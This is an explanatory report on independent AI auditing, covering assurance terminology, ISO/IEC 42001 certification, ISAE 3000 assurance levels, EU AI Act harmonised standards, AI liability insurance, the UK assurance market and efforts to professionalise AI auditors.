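# Independent AI auditing: standards, professional bodies, and demand from law, liability and insurance

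## What an independent AI audit is

An independent AI audit checks an AI system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria. The auditor did not build the system, does not sell or run it, and reports the findings. The idea comes from financial accounting, where an outside firm examines a company's books so that investors and lenders, who cannot examine them, have some reason to believe the published figures. The scope of AI audits is less settled. One auditor may test how accurately a system answers questions, while another may study only how its developer manages risk.

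### Four documents a buyer might see

Suppose a vendor sells an AI customer service agent that runs on a language model licensed from a large AI developer. The agent answers customers' questions, looks up their orders and can pay refunds of up to £200 without asking a human. A retailer is thinking of buying it but worries that it might refund people who aren't entitled to a refund, invent a returns policy, or give one customer another customer's address.

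The vendor will almost certainly offer its own test results, showing, say, that the agent handled 94% of 5,000 trial conversations correctly. If the vendor is honest, the retailer now knows how one version of the agent did on those conversations. The vendor is well placed to run the tests, because no outsider sees as much of how the product works. But it chose the conversations, decided what counted as correct, and could have run the test several times and reported only the best result. Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* makes the general complaint that buyers have no reliable, independent basis for knowing whether a system will perform as promised, and that vendors of good systems cannot credibly distinguish themselves from vendors of weak ones. Resaro sells AI assurance and so has an interest in saying this, but the description fits the retailer's position well enough.

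An outside evaluation of the model is done by someone other than the vendor, such as a testing laboratory. It might measure how often the underlying language model makes up facts or obeys instructions that a malicious user has hidden in a message. The retailer learns how the model behaved under the laboratory's conditions, but it is buying a whole agent. The agent also includes the vendor's instructions, a link to the order database and permission to move money, and any of these can cause a wrong refund. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, advises policymakers in *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* that assurance is most critical at the level of the whole system. An evaluation may also produce a score with no pass mark, in which case the retailer has to decide whether, say, a 2% rate of invented answers is tolerable.

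A certificate for the vendor's management processes is most likely based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. An outside body checks whether the vendor has put someone in charge of AI risks, assesses those risks, keeps records and corrects problems. This is useful because a vendor that tracks complaints will probably notice a refund error sooner than one that does not. But the certificate does not measure the agent itself, so two certified vendors could sell agents of very different quality.

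An auditor's signed opinion starts from the vendor's written claims. The vendor might claim that between 1 March and 31 May, version 4 of the agent paid no refund above £200 without human approval, and that at least 99% of the refunds it paid complied with the client's returns policy. The auditor checks a sample of refunds from the logs against the policy, tries to get the agent to pay more than £200 without approval, and signs a statement on whether the claims hold. This addresses the retailer's worry about refunds more directly than anything else on offer. However, the opinion covers only those claims, so the same agent could be leaking addresses. The opinion can also go out of date. If the AI developer replaces the underlying model in June, the opinion no longer describes the system in use.

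### Assurance, audit and the words around them

Each of these documents is a form of assurance. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) gives the usual British definition of assurance as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Measuring means gathering data on how a system works, and evaluating means judging its risks and effects, often against agreed benchmarks. Communicating covers anything from an internal dashboard to a public certificate. A vendor's own tests count as assurance under this definition because it does not require an outside assessor.

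*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, under which assurance covers the extent to which a system does everything its maker says it will "and nothing it should not do", respects the values of the organisation that uses it, and complies with the law. A tester can confirm that an agent pays valid refunds, but cannot check everything it should not do, because that list has no end. Providers told the DRCF, a forum of UK digital regulators, that there is no universally agreed definition of which services count as AI assurance.

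"Audit" is a less settled term, because some authors contrast it with assurance and others treat the two as nearly the same. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them on three grounds. In its account, an audit examines a system's outcomes, usually after release, and aims to find faults. Assurance also examines the processes that produced those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life, and aims to help the developer improve. The paper acknowledges that earlier researchers have used "audit" for much of what it calls assurance, and it counts audits as one major element of assurance.

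Their distinction is clear, but it leaves no good name for an outside check of a company's processes, which most people in business would call an audit. The wider sense is therefore more useful, and this report uses the terms as follows. *Assurance* is the umbrella term for measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system or its developer deserves trust in stated respects. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model or system does, with or without a pass mark. An *independent audit* is assurance in which an outside party checks outcomes, processes or both against stated criteria and reports the result. The laboratory's evaluation becomes part of an audit when an auditor uses it to decide whether the agent meets a criterion.

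*Certification* is a written statement by an outside body that something meets a standard. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), by CDEI, a body that advised the UK government on data and AI, lists products, services, organisations and individuals as things that can be certified. A buyer who sees the word "certified" therefore has to check which of these the certificate covers.

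*Accreditation*, one level above certification, is a formal finding that an organisation is competent and impartial enough to certify, test or inspect others. In the UK it comes from the national accreditation service, UKAS. UKAS gave BSI, the British standards body, its first accreditation for certifying companies against ISO/IEC 42001, which BSI (2025) announced on 17 November. According to UKAS's *Certification Body Accreditation*, users of accredited certification can be confident in the competence of the certifier's staff and the accuracy of the certifier's results. If BSI certifies the vendor of the customer-service agent, UKAS has checked BSI and BSI has checked the vendor's processes, but possibly neither has watched the agent handle a refund.

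This kind of assessment can be done by a first, second or third party, as BSI notes in its summary of the international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 17000. If the vendor tests its own agent, that is a first-party check. If the retailer runs the agent on last year's customer emails before signing, that is a second-party check, because the retailer has a buyer's interest in the result. A third party has neither the seller's interest nor the buyer's. Kim and colleagues use the term more loosely, for anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so on a literal reading another department of the same company could qualify. A third party also may not be impartial, since the vendor often pays for the assessment. ISO (2020) added "impartiality" and "independence" as two separate terms when it revised the vocabulary standard.

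### From criteria to reliance

An audit is useful only if it changes what somebody is prepared to do. CDEI takes its model from accounting, where an assurance engagement has five elements: a relationship between three parties, a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient and appropriate evidence, and a conclusion. In the example, the vendor is the responsible party, the auditor is the practitioner, the retailer is the user, and the subject matter is the agent's refunds. The auditor gathers evidence based on the criteria and uses it to form an opinion, which the retailer then decides to rely on, and any of these steps can fail.

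The simplest flaw in a criterion is vagueness. "The agent treats customers fairly" gives an auditor nothing to measure. According to CDEI, ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit rules, considers a rule auditable only if it is binary, meaning that a system either complies or does not. Where no agreed standard exists, each auditor has to invent the test, and the UK government's guide says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". A precise criterion can still be the wrong one. The vendor's claim that 99% of refunds paid were correct would be true even if the agent turned away nearly every customer with a valid case, because the figure excludes refusals.

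An auditor can have too little evidence or the wrong kind. Suppose the agent gets 5% of its refunds wrong. A random sample of 30 refunds would still contain no errors about one time in five. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the auditor needs a random sample of about 300 refunds with no errors. This calculation doesn't apply if the vendor chooses the sample. Auditors may also not get the evidence at all. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), assurance providers may need material ranging from training data and model parameters to records of how the developer updates the system, and companies withhold it for reasons that include commercial confidentiality.

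The auditor's opinion is a human judgement, and it can go further than the evidence. For example, an auditor might find no errors in 300 refunds and then state that the agent is reliable, which is a broader claim. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to sign that statement, and one who does not understand language models may sign it in good faith.

At the last step, the retailer can trust an audit too little or too much. It may ignore a sound audit because it can't tell a competent auditor from a poor one. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* argues that even the most rigorous evaluation can fall short if people doubt the evaluator's impartiality or competence. The retailer may also read too much into a credential. In focus groups for DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study by the UK's technology ministry, members of the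 public looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a certification mark. A retailer that takes the vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 badge as proof that the agent is safe is relying on a claim that nobody in the chain has made.

### Insurance terms

Parties other than the retailer might also rely on an audit. An insurer, for example, may bear the loss if the agent misleads customers or pays out money wrongly.

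The *premium* is the price a policyholder pays for cover. An *exclusion* is a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy, and insurers have begun to write them for AI. Many older policies do not mention AI. If the retailer's general liability policy neither expressly covers nor excludes losses that an AI agent causes, the retailer has *silent cover*, and may not learn whether the insurer will pay until it makes a claim. *Affirmative cover* is insurance that expressly names the AI losses it covers.

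Insurers also worry about *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. For example, a vendor with full cover for wrong refunds may spend less on preventing them. Another concern is *adverse selection*, which happens when an insurer cannot tell good risks from bad ones and charges everyone the same. Vendors who know that their agents are unreliable find the price attractive, while careful vendors find it too high, so the insurer ends up with the riskiest customers. An audit before the policy starts could help with adverse selection, and repeated audits could help with moral hazard.

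A *correlated loss* is one that hits many policyholders at once. Fires in separate towns are mostly unrelated, so an insurer can use premiums from many policyholders to cover the few who have losses. But if 500 vendors build on the same language model and an update causes it to make mistakes with refunds, all 500 may file claims in the same week. Auditing any one of those vendors would do little to reduce that risk.

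### The size of the field

The most widely quoted figures come from the UK, where DSIT estimated in 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services and employed about 12,600 people. Their gross value added (the value of their output minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it) was about £1.01 billion.

Few of these firms are independent auditors in the sense above. Only 84 specialise in assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion, a little over a third of the total. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms that sell assurance among other things, and 33 are in-house adopters. The 2024 analysis counts consulting, training and technical testing tools as assurance. It leaves out non-profits, universities and research institutes because they sell no commercial service, although some of them audit AI systems. The UK government's 2025 roadmap also gives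 a figure of 161 UK-based assurance firms, citing the same analysis, but does not explain how it fits with the 524.

The estimate is older than it looks. The underlying study appears to have been done under a contract that ran from November 2023 to March 2024, which Contracts Finder (2023) lists as a £159,725 award to the consultancy Frontier Economics.

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* forecasts a market of £6.53 billion in 2035. It assumes that the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, roughly 18% a year from the 2024 base, even if many of the present barriers remain. A year later, the government's roadmap gave a forecast of £18.8 billion for 2035, which requires growth of about 30% a year. The higher forecast holds only "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed", so it depends largely on how fast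 British companies take up AI. The government did not publish the model behind it in the roadmap. When BCS, the chartered institute for IT, announced that it would lead a government consortium to prepare a profession of AI assurance, it repeated the £18.8 billion figure, a nearly nineteen-fold rise. In the same announcement, the trade association techUK spoke of six-fold growth, in line with the lower forecast.

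Either forecast depends on customers buying assurance. DSIT estimated the gap between suppliers' turnover and what customers might spend at £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion. Its survey of 1,347 business leaders suggests that one reason for the gap is unfamiliarity with some assurance methods. Although 98% were familiar with risk assessments, only 35% were familiar with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Most of those who did buy assurance wanted to protect their reputation, and the cheapest respectable certificate may be enough for that.

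## The standards an AI audit can be measured against

Most published AI standards that an auditor could use cover companies and their certifiers rather than AI products. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers how the firms that certify such companies should work. ISAE 3000 and its American counterparts cover how a practitioner conducts an assurance engagement on almost any subject. Product requirements should come from the European standards that a committee is writing for the EU's AI Act, but most of those are still drafts.

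### How a company manages AI

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. According to ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, the standard's purpose is to establish policies, objectives and processes for developing, providing or using AI responsibly (*New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, 2025).

The company supplies most of the content of those policies. It has to set criteria that separate acceptable AI risks from unacceptable ones, as *ISO 42001 certification readiness*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate Consult, explains. The company then assesses its risks and the effects of its AI systems, and decides whether to accept, avoid, transfer or reduce each risk. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, such as a channel for staff to report concerns. The company records which controls it uses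 in a Statement of Applicability.

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers pharmacy customers' questions about over-the-counter medicines, and wants an ISO 42001 certificate. It first chooses which parts of the business and which AI systems the certificate will cover, known as the scope. It also determines whether it is a producer, provider or user of AI, a step described in the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

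The audit then has two stages, which the certifier LRQA describes in its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. Stage 1 usually takes two days. The auditor meets senior managers, reads the AI policy, risk assessment and Statement of Applicability, and reports any gaps the company should close before the next visit. A separate reviewer checks this work before LRQA confirms stage 2.

In stage 2 the auditor checks whether people do what the documents require. This typically takes one to three weeks, depending on scope, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*. At the pharmacy chatbot company, the auditor might pick several software releases and ask for the test records that the company's own procedure requires, or follow a few complaints to see whether they reached the person responsible. The company must also have completed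 at least one internal audit and one management review.

LRQA grades the nonconformities it finds by severity. A major nonconformity is a missing or failed part of the management system, or something that raises significant doubt about whether the company can meet its own policy or the law. It delays the certificate until a follow-up audit. A minor nonconformity is a weakness that has not yet done much damage. The auditor can recommend approval once the company has a plan to correct it, subject to another independent review.

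The certificate lasts three years. LRQA normally makes surveillance visits every six months, while the Cloud Security Alliance describes annual ones. On these visits the auditor reviews incidents, complaints and changes to the system. Finding a major nonconformity starts a process that can end in withdrawal of the certificate, and LRQA normally returns within three months. LRQA warns customers that auditors work from samples, so an area with no findings may still have problems.

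### A certified company with a dangerous product

Suppose the chatbot tells a customer with a cold that they can safely take a cold remedy on top of a full dose of paracetamol. The remedy also contains paracetamol, and the customer is hospitalised with liver damage.

The certificate can still be valid. The company may have listed wrong dosage advice as a risk, decided to tolerate one dangerous answer in 10,000, tested every release and stayed within that limit. If the chatbot answers 200,000 questions a month, the limit allows 20 dangerous ones. After the accident, the company may have logged the complaint, found the cause, corrected the chatbot and warned the pharmacies. A company that did all this has managed the risk as ISO/IEC 42001 requires, because the standard does not set an acceptable rate of wrong answers.

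Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, makes the same point about hiring software. Brown, who writes for the audit firm BABL AI, says that a company with excellent governance documents can still deploy a biased model, and that a management-system audit will not catch it. The last claim is slightly too strong, because LRQA's auditors require a company to show that its assessment of AI risks is relevant and appropriate. A good auditor could therefore ask why 20 dangerous answers a month is tolerable, but the standard contains no figure the auditor could propose instead.

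If the company had never considered dosage advice, or had left many similar complaints unread, the auditor could record a major nonconformity, which would put the certificate at risk. If the scope covered only the company's recruitment software, the accident would have no bearing on the certificate. A pharmacy chain considering the chatbot should therefore read the certificate's scope and ask to see the company's risk criteria.

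### How certifiers must work

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system certifiers (ISO, 2025). Its contents list includes conflicts of interest, the technical competence of staff, outsourcing, and the suspension of certificates. A mandatory annex covers how long an audit should take, which matters because a certifier can undercut its rivals by sending fewer people for fewer days.

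BSI (2025) presented the standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. It pointed to a shortage of qualified auditors and to doubts about the independence of AI developers that sell assurance. BSI sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so it gains if buyers become wary of cheaper rivals. The shortage is still plausible. ICAEW notes that the work requires technical, auditing, legal and ethical skills that one person rarely has.

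Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to decide which certifiers are competent. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of tech policy, warns that people sometimes mistake it for a standard for all AI audits, when it applies only to audits against ISO/IEC 42001. The standard could make the check on the chatbot company's risk process more thorough, but that check still would not test the chatbot's answers.

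### How an assurance engagement works

A practitioner who wants to give an opinion on the answers themselves can use the *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)*. The IAASB, the international board that writes auditing standards, wrote it for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. According to Brown's summary, it requires the practitioner to be competent, independent of the party responsible for the subject matter, and sceptical throughout. A companion standard, ISQM 1, governs quality control inside the practitioner's firm.

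ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to use *suitable* criteria but does not supply them, for AI or any other subject. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. They can come from a recognised body or be developed for the engagement. Brown says that most AI criteria today are developed for the engagement, so the practitioner has to do more work to establish that they are suitable.

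In the United States, accountants use the attestation standards of their professional body, the AICPA, which Brown regards as equivalent in substance. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*, one section of the standards contains concepts common to all engagements, the 200 series covers types of engagement, and the 300 series adds requirements for particular subjects. The AICPA proposed revisions to the general sections in February 2026 and took comments until 30 June. It expects to adopt them in 2027, and they would apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards*. The AICPA has also proposed new criteria for SOC 2 reports, in which accountants evaluate a company's controls over its information systems. KPMG expects those changes to cover emerging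 technologies such as AI.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Under ISAE 3000 a practitioner can offer two levels of assurance, and the difference shows in the sentence that the practitioner signs. Take the customer-service agent whose vendor claims that at least 99% of its refunds complied with the returns policy. For *reasonable* assurance, the higher level, the auditor would test a large random sample of refunds and check that the log is complete. The opinion could then read:

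"In our opinion, the vendor's statement that at least 99% of refunds complied with the returns policy is fairly stated, in all material respects."

For *limited* assurance the auditor does less. The work consists mainly of asking questions and looking for odd patterns in the figures, with further checks where the auditor thinks them necessary, according to Ciferi's *ISAE 3000 assurance engagements guide*. The auditor might ask staff how the agent applies the policy and compare refund totals from month to month. The conclusion takes a negative form:

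"Based on the work we performed, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the vendor's statement is not fairly stated, in all material respects."

An auditor who asks a few questions is less likely to find a problem than one who tests hundreds of refunds, so "nothing has come to our attention" is weaker evidence than it sounds. A hurried reader may miss this difference. "Material" means large enough to affect the decisions of the people who rely on the report. American accountants call the higher level an examination and the lower one a review. Neither level corresponds to a fixed probability of being right. The AI Assurance Levels, a scale proposed for audits of AI developers, are a separate scheme.

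### What a product must achieve

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, in general legal terms. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, supply the technical detail. In 2021, two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write them. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas that the committee must cover. Several concern the product directly, including accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, logging and human oversight.

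These standards are voluntary but have a legal effect that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to that standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise.

The work is late. The Commission moved its original deadline of April 2025 to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip the formal vote if it got a positive result at the enquiry stage, when national members and other interested parties comment on it. Comments on such a draft would wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A first edition can therefore contain faults that reviewers have already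 pointed out. The two bodies called the measure exceptional and temporary. The drafting process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal published its reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes how the standard covers a provider's governance, documentation and control of AI development, so like ISO/IEC 42001 it applies to the company. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot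 take its place, because the European Commission considers that ISO/IEC 42001's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires.

Draft standards closer to the product went out for enquiry in May 2026. The table draws on CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) and on iTeh Standards' catalogue entries for *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*.

| Subject | Draft | Dates |
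|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry from May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry from 7 May 2026; publication forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry from 28 May 2026; publication forecast for 30 May 2027 |

The Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement have been postponed to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to publication in the Official Journal. If the logging standard keeps to its forecast and takes as long, providers will have roughly three months to adapt to it before the duties begin.

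Even finished standards may not give an auditor a pass mark. The logging draft, for example, applies to every sector. A standard that broad can require a provider to measure accuracy and declare the result, but it can hardly set a limit on wrong answers about paracetamol.

American work on product testing is further from providing audit criteria. NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify companies against it. It groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In 2025 NIST began writing "zero drafts", early texts on subjects such as AI testing and documentation that standards committees can take over and develop. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. This guidance may help an auditor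 run a test properly, but the auditor would still need a criterion for what score is good enough. Private standards such as AIUC-1, which links certification of AI agents to insurance, are meant to supply criteria sooner.

### Whether accountants' rules are enough

Brown argues that the AI field is wasting effort by redesigning a profession that already exists, because an audit works the same way whether the claim is about profits or a chatbot. ISAE 3000 and its companion standards already cover independence, evidence, reporting and quality control. On this view, the field mainly lacks suitable criteria for how AI systems behave.

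Brown's main evidence is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including their recommendation algorithms. The Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. According to Brown, the big accountancy firms could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk management process. They had difficulty judging how the algorithms behaved, because criteria for that were largely absent and each firm had to develop its own.

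BABL AI lobbied for this audit design and trains AI auditors, so Brown is not a neutral judge of it. The example is also weaker evidence than Brown suggests, because most of the requirements were procedural and few people doubted that accountants could audit procedures. The old rules have had little testing on the behaviour of algorithms, which is where AI is supposed to be different.

The case against Brown is that AI systems change too fast, and the tests for them are too immature, for the accountants' procedures to fit. A random sample of about 300 with no errors was enough to check the 1% limit on refund errors. Checking the pharmacy chatbot's limit of one dangerous answer in 10,000 at the same level of confidence would require about 30,000 answers, none of them dangerous. A pharmacist would need 500 hours to read them at one a minute, and an update to the underlying model the following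 month would make the result out of date.

A standard set of test questions would be cheaper, but Resaro points out that such benchmarks stay fixed while real conditions vary, and that vendors learn to optimise for them. Resaro also notes that a score that is acceptable for one use may be dangerous for another. Legislators have not agreed on a standard either. New York City, Colorado and Illinois have different rules for assessing hiring software for bias, according to ACCA and EY's *AI assessments*.

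Materiality is also harder to judge for a chatbot than for a company's accounts. An accountant can overlook a £500 error in a large company's accounts because it is too small to affect the overall assessment of its finances. But a chatbot answer that leads to a customer's death is material even if it is one of 200,000. An auditor of the chatbot would have to weigh errors by severity, and there is no settled way to do that.

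Brown accepts much of this. The same essay lists sample sizes, variable outputs, materiality and the technical competence of auditors as unsolved questions. Auditors therefore lack agreed ways to gather and weigh evidence, as well as criteria. But these gaps do not justify new rules on independence or reporting. An auditor should not own shares in the developer, however often the model changes, and ISAE 3000 allows a narrow opinion on one version of a system over stated dates. The buyer, however, mostly cares about next month's version. The auditor can repeat the tests after every important change, which is expensive, or can audit how the vendor decides when a change needs new tests, which is cheaper but goes back to auditing a process.

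### Auditing a developer against its own framework

The shortage of criteria most affects the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The European standards in preparation concern high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the European Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice, but following it does not bring the same presumption of compliance as following the standards would. Several of these companies have also published safety frameworks, in which they say which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. An auditor can use such a framework as the criteria.

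A framework might include this commitment: "Before releasing a model, we will test whether it gives a novice significant help in making a biological weapon, and we will release it only with adequate safeguards." An auditor can check whether the developer ran the tests before the release, whether it tested the version it released, and who approved the decision. A developer that skipped the tests would fail the audit. Such an audit is useful because outsiders can read the framework but cannot see whether the developer follows it.

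The words "significant" and "adequate" are harder to audit. A company that decides for itself what they mean will nearly always comply. If the auditor decides, two auditors may reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, so the criterion is not reliable in the sense that ISAE 3000 requires. The framework may also omit important risks, such as theft of the model, and an auditor who checked only the written commitments would have no reason to examine how well the model is protected.

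The most obvious weakness of using a company's own framework as an audit standard is that it isn't neutral, because the company being audited wrote it. If a test in May shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the company can raise the threshold and release the model in June while fully complying with the revised framework. An auditor can limit this problem by agreeing with the company at the start which version of the framework applies and by reporting every later change.

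Letting developers write their own criteria also rewards them for promising little. A company with ten precise commitments may break one, while a rival with three vague ones passes easily, and a buyer who compares only the results will prefer the rival. An auditor should therefore report separately on whether the developer kept its commitments and whether those commitments were suitable criteria. If they were too vague to test, the auditor should decline to give an opinion on compliance.

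## Who vouches for the auditors

In the UK and the US, a firm currently needs no special licence to sell an AI audit. Several professional bodies offer related credentials, a UK consortium is preparing for an AI auditing profession, and California will require some AI auditors to register from 2029. None of this yet matches the assurance a client gets from a chartered accountant, whose institute has tested their competence and can expel them for misconduct.

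### Four ways to vouch for an auditor

Suppose a firm of twelve people offers to audit the pharmacy chatbot. One option is to vouch for the lead auditor rather than the firm. The UK government's 2025 roadmap distinguishes professional certification, in which the auditor learns a subject and gains a qualification in it, from professional registration, in which an authority assesses the auditor's existing skills and experience against a professional standard. Either credential belongs to the person, so the firm loses it if the lead auditor leaves. It is also weak evidence of how the other eleven people work.

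Process certification shows the pharmacy chain that the firm follows a consistent procedure for one part of its work, such as testing how accurate a chatbot's answers are. The certificate would not cover other parts of the audit, which might include testing the chatbot's security and checking how it handles health data.

A body such as UKAS can vouch for the firm itself by accrediting it. Accreditation is probably the most informative of the private options, provided the buyer checks what work it covers. For example, accreditation to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 does not show that a firm can judge an AI system's advice about paracetamol.

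A government can also keep its own list of auditors. Getting on the list may require proof of expertise (usually called designation) or little more than a form and a fee (usually called registration). Unlike a private body, a government can ban anyone not on its list from selling audits. An auditor expelled from a professional body can keep selling them unless the law or customers insist on membership.

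### Why the UK started with individuals

The UK roadmap compared certifying or registering individuals, certifying processes and accrediting firms. Certificates in AI assurance already existed in September 2025, but the government found their quality hard to establish, and none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. The roadmap also cited a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm.

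The government decided against process certification for now, mainly because the methods are still unsettled. Certifying one way of testing for bias could imply that experts agree on it when they do not. It could also discourage the firm from improving the method, since an updated method might need a new certificate. The roadmap also warns that approval under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, takes six months to a year on average, and that many firms stay out because of the price. A delay that long would be worse for AI, because the models the auditor meant to test might have been replaced before the certificate arrived.

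Accrediting firms is difficult because AI assurance covers such a wide range of services. A firm that attacks language models to find their weaknesses has little in common with one that reviews a bank's hiring policy, so a single set of requirements would be either very long or very vague. The government thought the most feasible near-term step was accredited certification of the assurance firms' own management systems. Such certification has the same limitation as ISO/IEC 42001, because a well-run audit firm can still reach wrong conclusions.

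That left vouching for individual auditors, the option the government thought had the most potential in the near term. But it wrote that setting up a regulated industry body and a professional standard immediately "may be premature". Nobody had agreed which skills an AI auditor needs. It was also unclear where AI auditing ended and neighbouring fields such as data science, cybersecurity and data privacy began, and most of the courses and qualifications a profession depends on did not exist.

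Research by the UK government and the Alan Turing Institute, the country's national institute for data science and AI, found that assurance providers train their auditors in house because useful courses are scarce and expensive. People who audit governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while people who run technical tests need deeper knowledge of complex systems. All of them need to understand risks, regulation and the sector they work in, and be able to judge a system's wider effects on society.

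An exam introduced too early can test the wrong material and mislead buyers. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all would-be AI auditors are competent, and that such an exam passes 95% of the competent ones and 60% of the others. About 61% of certified auditors would then be competent, compared with 50% of all candidates. A buyer who treated the certificate as proof of competence would be wrong nearly four times in ten.

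Waiting also has a drawback, since buyers have to rely on reputation in the meantime. The roadmap sets tasks for the first year but no date by which Britain should have certified AI auditors. It suggests that auditing could be the first specialism to get a certification scheme, because it is more mature than the rest of the assurance market. It cites the UK Cyber Security Council as a model, which has a common standard of competence and commitment for cybersecurity workers and recognised specialisms.

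### The AI Assurance Consortium

The AI Assurance Consortium, which DSIT convened and BCS chairs, is responsible for this preparatory work. It launched in June 2026, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). BCS describes the consortium's members as professional bodies, standards organisations, companies, civil society and independent experts. techUK leads an Industry Advisory Group meant to represent companies that build assurance tools and companies that buy AI. The National Physical Laboratory (the UK's measurement institute) and the government's AI Security Institute lead related work on measurement and innovation.

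The consortium has to produce three things in its first year, which runs to about June 2027:

- a voluntary code of ethics for people who work in AI assurance
- a framework of the skills and competencies that different assurance roles require
- guidance on the information that assurance providers need from their clients

The skills framework is probably the most important of these, because a future exam would have to be based on it. The guidance on information could help sooner, because an auditor could show it to a client who refuses to hand over test records. The client could still refuse.

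The code of ethics will have less effect at first. It is voluntary, so it doesn't bind auditors who don't sign it, and the first-year plan doesn't include a body to hear complaints against those who do. A professional body could later use the code to discipline its members if it requires them to follow it.

BCS has an interest in what the consortium recommends. It had already called for AI assurance professionals to be registered, and techUK says BCS brings "certification expertise" to the project. If the consortium recommends a professional certificate, BCS is an obvious candidate to issue it. This is not a reason to exclude BCS, because setting up a profession would be difficult without the bodies that run existing ones. Given its interest, though, it is important that the buyers and civil-society members can argue for a harder exam, or for a different body to run it.

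### Disagreement among auditors

The consortium will have to settle questions on which practitioners disagree. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts on behalf of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group. They had experience of auditing AI, evaluating models, writing technical standards, or providing training and certification. The researchers asked them what AI assurance is for, what a professional third-party industry could contribute and what it would need to work well.

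The interviewees agreed in general terms that assurance should help establish whether AI systems, and companies' claims about them, deserve trust. They also named the same three areas of expertise: technical knowledge, law and policy, and risk management. One wanted people who can turn legal requirements into technical specifications, which is close to what an auditor does when writing a test for a vague criterion.

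When asked about practice, however, interviewees described the core activities so differently that Groves and colleagues found no coherent set that could be called AI assurance. Several people with a background in fields such as financial services objected to loose use of the word "audit", which has a specific regulatory meaning in those fields. Others used it as convenient shorthand when talking to clients. A professional body would have to choose between these views before it could say who is eligible to join.

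Most interviewees doubted that one person could be expert in technology, law and risk management, and preferred teams of specialists. This complicates a plan that starts with certifying individuals. At the twelve-person firm, a data scientist, a lawyer and a pharmacist might together be well qualified to audit the chatbot, although each would fail an exam that covered everything. The report proposes modular certification, so that people can qualify in the parts of the work they do. Someone would still have to check that the team as a whole has the right mix of skills, which is closer to accrediting a firm.

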